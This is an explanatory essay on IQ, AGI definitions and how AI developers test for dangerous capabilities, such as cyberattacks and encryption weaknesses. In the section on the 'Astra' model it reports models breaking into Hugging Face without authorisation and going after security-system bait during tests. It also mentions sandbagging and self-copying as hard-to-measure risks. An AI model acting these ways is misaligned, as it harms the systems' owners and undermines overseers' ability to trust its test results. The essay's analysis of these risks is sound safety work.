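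Klainerman mainly emphasizes people's ability to question the terms of a problem and invent new concepts. He compares two mathematicians who worked on fifth-degree equations. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained which equations such formulas can solve, by studying the symmetries among each equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's recent successes have come in settings that suit it, where people have already posed the questions and developed the relevant concepts.

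His explanation is that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them. This is only partly true because, as he says in an endnote, some systems also learn from feedback on their own attempts at problems, so their training does include false starts. It is hard to tell whether Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the month after his essay, contains new concepts of the kind he has in mind, because no human fully understands it yet.

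Klainerman also thinks that hunger, pain, fear and desire shape human thought, and that cameras and mechanical limbs won't give a machine these experiences. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) agree with Klainerman about embodiment but not about invention. They attribute achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories to language and four other ingredients: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They conclude that chatbots lack only embodiment and, apparently, self-awareness.

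Klainerman calls fears of extinction exaggerated, but he still worries that people will use AI to gain power, manipulate or coerce others, and avoid responsibility. He adds that AI can do damage through mistakes or loss of control even if nobody intends harm. None of these harms requires a machine to have ambitions of its own. A person with a harmful goal can supply the goal and much of the judgement that the machine lacks.

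### Knowing how

In 1945 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. A person can know many facts about bicycles and still be unable to ride one. Ryle argued that know-how can't consist entirely of knowing rules. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying that rule intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule.

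In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Barry Smith (2024) applies this distinction to AI, drawing mainly on the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In Polanyi's example, trainee radiologists gradually learn to see what is in an X-ray while listening to an expert describe it. Experienced scientists develop a sense of whose results to trust and which oddities in the data are worth pursuing. They can't fully state the rules they follow, so their pupils have to learn by working alongside them. Smith concludes that AI will fail at many tasks that depend on such knowledge, including settling disputes, managing a company and interpreting medical scans.

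Smith is right that IQ tests barely touch this kind of knowledge. But neural networks learn from examples, so people's inability to state the rules of a skill is a poor reason to think that machines can't learn it. Smith mentions that English speakers pronounce "th" differently in "this" and "thing", usually without noticing. Speech programs can learn this difference from recordings. Scan reading is also a bad example for him. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues reported that an AI system outperformed all six radiologists in a test of detecting breast cancer on mammograms, though treating a patient involves much more than reading scans.

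Part of Smith's argument is older than the systems he applies it to. In *Knowing How vs. Knowing That* (1988), he wrote that computer models based on a "purely discursive" view of knowledge may be unable to match people's spontaneous responses to context. That was a good objection at the time, when engineers built many programs from explicit rules. The 2024 paper repeats the sentence almost word for word, changing "may be" to "will be", but language models aren't built from such rules.

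Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state causes all the behaviour that the rule would explain. This is much narrower than knowing how to look after a child, so it doesn't refute Smith, but it does show that machines can acquire some unstated knowledge. A more modest version of Smith's worry seems right: people leave few records of much of their practical knowledge, so models have had less chance to learn it.

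### Do these abilities come apart from IQ in people?

A test score can predict abilities the test doesn't measure. Matrix puzzles don't test memory, but people who do well on them tend to have good memories. If people with high IQs always had good judgement, leaving judgement out of the test would matter little when testing people.

In *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry gives a reason to think IQ tests miss some abilities. Test designers discarded questions when people who did well on the rest of the test didn't also do well on them, even if the questions looked like good measures of intelligence. The remaining questions tend to be abstract, with one right answer, and people must answer them without tools or help from friends. Curry says that IQ scores only weakly predict rationality and judgement, and don't predict prudence at all. The claim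 about prudence is too strong, because a 2008 review of 24 studies by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found that people with higher scores were somewhat more willing to wait for a larger reward, with a correlation of about 0.23.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have done much of the research on rationality. In one 2008 experiment, they told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in a vehicle it hit. When the car was German, 78% of the students thought America should ban it, but when it was American, only 51% thought Germany should. Students with high scores on the SAT, which correlates strongly with IQ, favoured their own country as much as the others did.

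Another of their 2008 papers covered seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to students' SAT scores. The scores didn't predict whether the wording of a choice or an irrelevant number would sway students, or whether they would persist with something because they had already paid for it.

Intelligence helps people avoid some other errors. In the pair's 1998 studies, SAT scores correlated at 0.47 with correctly judging whether a conclusion follows logically when it clashes with common knowledge, and at 0.35 with statistical reasoning. The correlation with outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, was only −0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation between students.

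The low correlations probably understate the connection, because university students have a narrow range of scores and researchers often measured a bias with only one or two questions. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined 20 subtests into an overall rationality test, which they published in 2016. Scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. The cognitive reflection test checks whether people stop and think by asking questions whose obvious answers are wrong. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) cites evidence that scores on this test also depend heavily on general intelligence and skill with numbers. Curry's phrase "weak predictor" therefore fits many single biases but not rationality as a whole.

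Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, thinks practical intelligence is largely separate from the kind that IQ tests measure. He and Richard Wagner gave people descriptions of problems at work, asked them to rate possible responses, and scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of experts. Among 45 managers on a leadership course, these scores correlated 0.61 with performance in a management simulation, compared with 0.38 for IQ, and scores on the two tests were nearly unrelated. Sternberg and other colleagues also tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines. The children who knew more tended to do slightly worse on vocabulary tests.

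In a long critique of this research published in 2003, Linda Gottfredson argued that Sternberg had based sweeping claims on a few small studies, reported them selectively, and neglected a much larger body of evidence that general intelligence matters at work. Managers and students at selective universities also vary less in IQ than the general population, so studying them makes IQ look less important than it is. Sternberg replied in the same issue of the journal that she had judged a broad research programme by one part of it. He said the general factor was useful but did not fully account for intelligence.

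Later evidence supports a position between theirs. Employers use many tests like Sternberg's, and Michael McDaniel and colleagues reviewed them in 2007. Scores correlated at 0.35 with cognitive ability when test-takers had to identify the best response, and at 0.19 when they had to say what they would actually do. Adding one of these tests to an ability test raised the correlation with job performance by only 0.03 to 0.05.

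Even with these correlations, many clever people could have poor judgement. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 implies that about 23% of people with an IQ of 130 score below average on a test of practical judgement. With a correlation of 0.7, as for the overall rationality test, only about 2.5% would score below average. IQ is therefore a fair guide to how well people reason but a poor guide to how well they handle practical situations. Neither figure applies to AI systems, for which researchers would have to measure the correlations again.

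### Would a wider test close the gap?

One way to address a test's narrowness is to test more abilities, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which developed partly from John Carroll's three layers of ability. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of that theory, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI.

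The definition covers ten broad abilities worth up to 10 points each, so 100 points means AGI. Within each ability, the team specified narrower tasks, many adapted from tests for people. Graders can use the best tests available instead of a fixed set of questions. This reduces the problem of leaked answers but leaves more to the graders' judgement.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
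| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Matrix puzzles count towards induction, the part of reasoning that involves working out a rule from examples. Induction is worth 4 of the 100 points, so a model that became perfect at matrix puzzles but improved at nothing else would gain at most 4 points.

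Both models scored zero for storing new memories because they stop learning when their training ends. Developers work around this by giving a model long records to reread, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". The adapter that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 seems to be one such workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these methods to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

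They also warn against relying on the total, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to simple averages because they let strengths make up for weaknesses. If you multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero instead of 57%, because at least one of its scores is zero.

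In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other results suggest that newer models would do better. Khoja and Hiscott wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 lost reasoning points mainly on visual puzzles. By July 2026, the leading models did as well on pictures of matrix puzzles as on descriptions of them. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. He and Hiscott saw memory storage as the main obstacle, and thought it needed a breakthrough but not a completely new kind of AI.

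Even a perfect score would not cover physical abilities. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) list 16 domains of human ability, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes six of the 16. They left out physical abilities on purpose, because they wanted to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". A rival measure in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but includes a sensory and motor domain.

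*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgement that no technical fact can settle. What a test should include also depends on its purpose. A test has to cover touch and movement to show whether a machine could replace a nurse, but not to show whether it could hack computers.

The definition also omits most of what Klainerman had in mind. Planning is worth a single point, and the examiner supplies the goal. In the sample question, the system must fit three European cities into a 14-day trip, with limits on flights and a friend to meet, but it earns no points for asking whether the trip is a good idea. No task requires inventing a concept. The wider test fills much of the gap in perception and memory but very little of the gap in judgement.

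### Untested, hard to test or untestable

Some of these gaps exist only because nobody has run the tests. Clinicians already measure dexterity by timing how quickly people put pegs into holes, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed asking a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. When GPT-6 Astra's release led to claims that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with many proposed tests and found that some of the relevant abilities had never been evaluated.

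Invention is much harder to test because there is no answer key. Galois died in 1832, his main paper on equations appeared in 1846, and its importance became clear only over the following decades. An examiner in 1832 could not have marked it reliably. Sternberg's method of comparing answers with those of experts doesn't help, because a person loses marks for answers better than theirs. Tests of whether a goal is worthwhile have the same problem, and people also disagree about values.

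It is easier to test whether a system knows when to give up. An examiner can mix solvable and unsolvable problems and charge for time. Another hour of work is worthwhile only if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the hour produces a solution, V is the value of the solution and c is the cost of the hour. If a solution is worth $1,000 and an hour costs $20, a solver should continue when the chance is 5% and stop when it falls to 1%. The examiner knows which problems have solutions, so the marking doesn't depend on taste. Real projects are messier, since p and V are usually guesses.

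Even a well-designed test can mislead. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), wants AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to slight movements people made when he reached the right number. An AI system could likewise seem to show good judgement by picking up hints in an examiner's wording.

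If Klainerman is right that bodily experience shapes thought, it must affect what people choose and create, and researchers could test for those effects. It may be impossible in principle to test what hunger or pain feels like, but anything that doesn't affect a system's behaviour can't make the system more or less dangerous.

A system may not need all of these abilities to do great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI as they define it, including systems able to create a pandemic virus or attack a country's power grid.

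## Which abilities would make an AI system dangerous?

Most professional AI risk assessors start from a particular harm, identify the abilities a system would need to cause it, and test for those abilities, rather than trying to settle whether the system is intelligent.

In a 2023 paper on testing AI models for extreme risks, Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computers, acquiring weapons, manipulating people, planning over long periods and building new AI systems. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against people's wishes.

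Consider an attack on a regional power company. The attacker has to get into the office network, move from there to the computers that control the switches, avoid detection and cut the supply. An assessor can test whether a model manages each of these steps, and whether it can manage them in sequence. The assessor then has to consider who could use the model, whether they (or the model) would attempt the attack, and how well the company defends itself. A rough formula for the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

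N × a × s × d

where N is the number of people who want to carry out the attack, a is the share who can get the model's help, s is the chance that the help is good enough, and d is the chance that the defences fail. Suppose that N is 1,000, a is 10%, s is 1% and d is 50%. The expected number is 0.5 a year. If a better model raises s to 5%, the number rises to 2.5. If its developer also restricts access so that a falls to 1%, the number is 0.25, so the better model does less harm than the old one. The formula leaves out attacks that a model starts by itself, which need a separate estimate.

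An AI system doesn't have to be an AGI to be dangerous. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage and had no intelligence at all. Consciousness doesn't matter either, since a power cut is equally harmful whether or not the system that caused it felt anything. A proof that AGI is impossible would therefore rule out only one kind of dangerous system. Conversely, a system that met every definition of AGI might do little harm if it had no access to anything important.

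### Thresholds at three companies

AI companies have turned this view into rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and there must be a plausible way for it to lead to harm. That harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to undo.

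Three areas meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself using laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal |
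| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer | Does AI research without people, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or if someone stole it.

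Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, depending on whether a model can help people make known weapons or new ones. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections designed for dangerous models because its tests could no longer clearly rule out the danger, although it had not established that the model needed them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. Its testers set a warning threshold below each level, so that a model that improves between two rounds of tests is less likely to pass the level unnoticed.

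The companies disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Manipulation does appear in a separate OpenAI document on how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

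Each threshold at the three companies describes something a model could do or help a person do, not a score on an IQ test or any other general test. Test results are evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold, and experts must judge whether that evidence is good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, finds that companies' policies commonly include conditions for halting development and a promise to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities.

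### A model that reached "Critical"

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it said that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

According to the second announcement, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write code to exploit publicly known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have contained material from the test, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Researchers had made those flaws public only between June and August. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. During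 the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra harder targets. It built an attack on a well-protected browser that only required the browser to open a file. The attack broke out of the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account complete control.

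These demonstrations are much better grounds for concern than a score on a matrix test. They show ability directly, so they don't depend on any theory of what the model understands. But they show it under OpenAI's conditions, with the safeguards relaxed. OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if criminals used it or if it did something nobody had authorised, as some of OpenAI's models had recently done when they broke into the company Hugging Face.

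OpenAI reported progress on both. In tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI set very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, behaved better in both comparisons, which no test of ability could have revealed.

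A refusal rate of 91.5% protects less if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and monitoring. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

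OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its own safeguards were adequate. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified what adequate safeguards are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online in April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI later worked out much of that response in a few weeks under pressure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, and a monitoring system that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. It also says that OpenAI needed to go beyond the framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and soon released the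 model as GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model (OpenAI, 2026).

So the threshold changed what OpenAI did, somewhat to the company's disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it changed enough.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Astra's attacks needed programming skill and a lot of trial and error. A second case began with mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards that the US government has chosen to resist quantum computers. They didn't name any algorithms and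 are keeping their methods secret.

Encryption depends on problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, for example, but if the primes are large enough, no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Cryptographers trust a system because many clever people have tried and failed to break it, so an AI system that is better at mathematics than those people could find a way to break it that they missed.

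A cryptographic algorithm can have a weakness and still be impractical to break. Suppose an attacker needs 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a key by brute force and can do a billion billion steps a second. The search would take about 11 trillion years. A discovery that reduced the work to 2<sup>100</sup> steps would make the search roughly 270 million times faster. Cryptographers would consider that a disaster for the algorithm's reputation, but the search would still take 40,000 years. At 2<sup>80</sup> steps, it would take two weeks. Outsiders don't know where in this range the new findings fall.

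US agencies gave conflicting assessments of the threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies said the discoveries affected some systems in current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that the NSA's own notice, issued the same day, called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch to the new algorithms quickly.

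These statements may be compatible. A flaw that is useless to criminals today could be serious for military secrets, because a foreign government can record encrypted messages now and read them once its methods improve. Both companies have brought forward their switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the problem seriously.

The discovery bears on Landgrebe and Smith's argument that we have no reason to fear superintelligence because mathematical models are limited. Codes are mathematics, and computers are logic systems in their sense. Even if they are right about the limits of machines, banking, communications and electricity all depend on systems well within those limits. A machine could therefore undermine the security of a family or a business even if it were hopeless at running either.

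Mathematical ability, however, leads to harm only if someone turns the weakness into a practical method, obtains the encrypted data, pays for the computing and wants to do damage. In this case, the people who found the weaknesses reported them to the government and restricted access to them. The same ability also helps defenders, who can replace a weak system only after they learn that it is weak. Because the companies have not published their methods, nobody outside can tell how much of the work was done by the models and how much by the researchers.

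This restraint may not last elsewhere. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect such abilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile governments. The agencies use "SI", short for super intelligence, to describe today's leading models, but their warning doesn't depend on that term.

### Can a general score give warning?

Even if danger comes from particular abilities, a general score could still be a useful warning. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that does unusually well overall is also more likely to be good at hacking.

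The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the best general score for this purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

where C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model m, D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark b, α<sub>b</sub> is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so two models can get comparable scores even if they took different tests.

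In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 has the highest ECI score, 162.48. These scores are not IQs, though they look like them. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. If Epoch had fixed them at 0 and 1, Claude Fable 5 would score 1.62, and the index would contain the same information. Epoch also didn't test a sample of people to set the average at 100, as IQ tests do. LLaMA-13B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, scores 99.92, but nobody thinks it was as clever as the average person.

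The scores are also estimates. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, and an earlier snapshot from Epoch AI put its score at 161.00. The index is still a useful record of the general trend. Until late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, the leading score rose by about 6 points a year. It rose by about 14 points a year afterwards.

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues studied how closely general scores track dangerous abilities. They combined dozens of language models' results on standard benchmarks into one general score for each model, then checked how it correlated with the models' results on tests that other researchers had proposed as measures of safety. Many of those tests turned out to measure mostly general ability. Models with higher general scores also tended to know more hazardous facts about biology, chemistry and hacking, as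 measured by a multiple-choice test with more than 3,600 questions.

That correlation is about as strong as one would expect, since it compares one written exam with several others. There is less evidence on practical abilities, and it is less clear-cut. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond the general factor. The main one separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ in how well they work as agents, which matters for a cyberattack.

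Even with a very high correlation of 0.9 between general scores and hacking ability, models with the same general score could still differ considerably in hacking ability. The spread of hacking ability among them would be √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the spread among all models.

In 2025, OpenAI's models improved sharply at a hacking exercise while its main models' general scores barely changed. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. The ordinary version of GPT-5.1, released the same month as Codex-Max, had a score of 149.63 on Epoch's index of general capability (ECI), slightly below GPT-5's. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch's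 table has no score for Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained for long programming jobs.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It scored 156.22 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while GPT-5.2 Pro, released two months earlier, had scored 155.07, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the summer, no newly released model beat the score that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. Epoch's data from 1 September doesn't include Astra, which only OpenAI and its partners could test, so people who relied on the index couldn't have learned about Astra from it.

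General scores and danger both rose over roughly the year from GPT-5 to the models of summer 2026. The scores are a reasonable guide to when to start testing more carefully, but they are poor at identifying which model has crossed a danger threshold. An IQ score from matrix puzzles should be a worse guide than the ECI because it covers a much narrower range of abilities.

OpenAI itself now wants a general measure to play a larger part. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base these limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

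exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

Their reason is that even a system that fully shares our aims could slip out of human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. This is a serious challenge to any list of dangerous abilities, because nobody can write down in advance every route to harm that such a system might find. A limit on general ability might prevent harms that a list misses. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which have been a large part of recent progress. Outsiders also can't check the values that OpenAI has published, because they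 come from its internal code.

### What capability tests can miss

Tests of dangerous abilities have many of the faults of intelligence tests. Questions leak, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A written biology test may not show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. The test setup can also matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored about 63% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and nearly 100% in another. If a company's testers use a poor setup, they may pass a model that becomes dangerous once a customer connects it to better tools.

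A capability test is therefore more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a well-protected browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have used the wrong tools or given it too little time, or the model may have failed on purpose. This is why the companies' announcements so often use the phrase "cannot rule out". The standard is cautious, but it also means that a company can apply strict safeguards to a harmless model, or argue for years about whether it has ruled something out.

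A test can also miss an ability because nobody thought to look for it. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds cover flaws in software and attacks on protected targets, but don't mention mathematical weaknesses in encryption. The two companies found the problem before releasing the models because they were testing for cryptographic ability anyway, but other companies may not have been. OpenAI also requires a tracked ability to be measurable. The abilities this excludes may be among the most dangerous, though it is sensible to set thresholds only where someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. The company keeps several hard-to-measure abilities on a separate list for further research, including a model's ability to act alone for long periods, copy itself and deliberately do badly on tests. The last of OpenAI's five criteria also excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could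 in principle repair.

Dangerous abilities can also improve suddenly. As with the freelance projects, a small gain in reliability at each step of an exploit can turn repeated failure into success. When a hacking score rises from 27% to 76% in three months, there is little time to prepare. Google DeepMind sets early alarms for this reason, but it has to assume a maximum rate of improvement, and a model could exceed it.

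Finally, a capability test doesn't measure how likely harm is. Most locksmiths could break into most houses, but burglary rates depend very little on how good locksmiths are. In the formula for attacks on a power company, a capability test estimates only s. Estimates of how many people want to carry out such an attack come from police and intelligence work, and are very uncertain for attacks that nobody has yet attempted.

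It is also hard to estimate how likely the model is to act by itself. If testers give a model 300 chances to do something forbidden and it never does, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of doing so is below about 1%. If the model does a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 forbidden actions daily. Testers can lower the limit by running more tests, but only for situations that resemble the ones they thought of.

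## Can a system with weak perception and no body do serious harm?

All the dangerous abilities that OpenAI found in Astra work through a computer. Some people find this reassuring, because an AI system that miscounts the eggs in a tray and can't pick one up seems unlikely to hurt many people, whatever it scores on a matrix test.

Even if a machine needs a body to be truly intelligent, it may not need one to do serious harm. Shutting down a power company's computers, for example, doesn't require physical skills like riding a bicycle.

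### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve our ancestors' senses and muscles, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easy because large parts of the brain do it without our noticing.

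Training data offers a second explanation. People have published trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded how tightly to grip a wet glass.

IQ tests don't reveal the paradox because they leave out some of the skills that are hardest for machines. Test designers keep questions on which people's scores differ, and nearly every adult can cross a cluttered room or find a key in a drawer, so they leave those tasks out. Pothos and Widdows point out that we don't call someone intelligent for learning to walk, because we expect it of everyone.

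### Does intelligence need a body?

Supporters of the embodiment thesis go further than Moravec. They think intelligence grows out of sensing and acting, so a system trained only on text lacks something that more text can't supply. In 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI researchers had been wrong to start with chess and logic, and should first build machines that could get around as well as an insect. The same year, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a program that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines words using other words but never connects them to the things they refer to.

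In the best-known experiment on the subject, in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small arena. There, one kitten walked around in a harness that moved a basket carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. The kittens that were carried did neither until they had moved freely in the light for a couple of days.

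Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, call language models' abilities "superficial and brittle". They say researchers must solve several problems before AI can reach human-level general intelligence, including embodiment and linking symbols to real things.

One version of the thesis predicts that a system will fail at tasks people find routine if it can't examine a complicated scene as they do, by looking, forming a guess and looking again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 85 tasks, including following a rope through a tangle and counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and more reasoning time barely helped. Coding agents that could write programs to analyse the pictures scored between 24.7%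 and 50.6%, which is still poor but shows that software can make up for part of the missing skill. The test dates from July 2026, so it doesn't include the stronger models released that autumn.

Looking and acting clearly help, but the case that intelligence needs a body is weaker. Children with spinal muscular atrophy have very weak muscles, and many never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found that children with the condition scored at least as well on intelligence tests as their healthy siblings and other children. These children can still see, hear and touch, so the finding is evidence only against the idea that intelligence needs a lot of movement.

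AI systems are better evidence, since they have no bodies. Claude's share of the work on the Riemann hypothesis required no senses. On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore and act, but only by choosing moves in a game. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what had happened. Acting may well be important for learning, but acting through a keyboard can be enough.

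### What AI systems can see in late 2026

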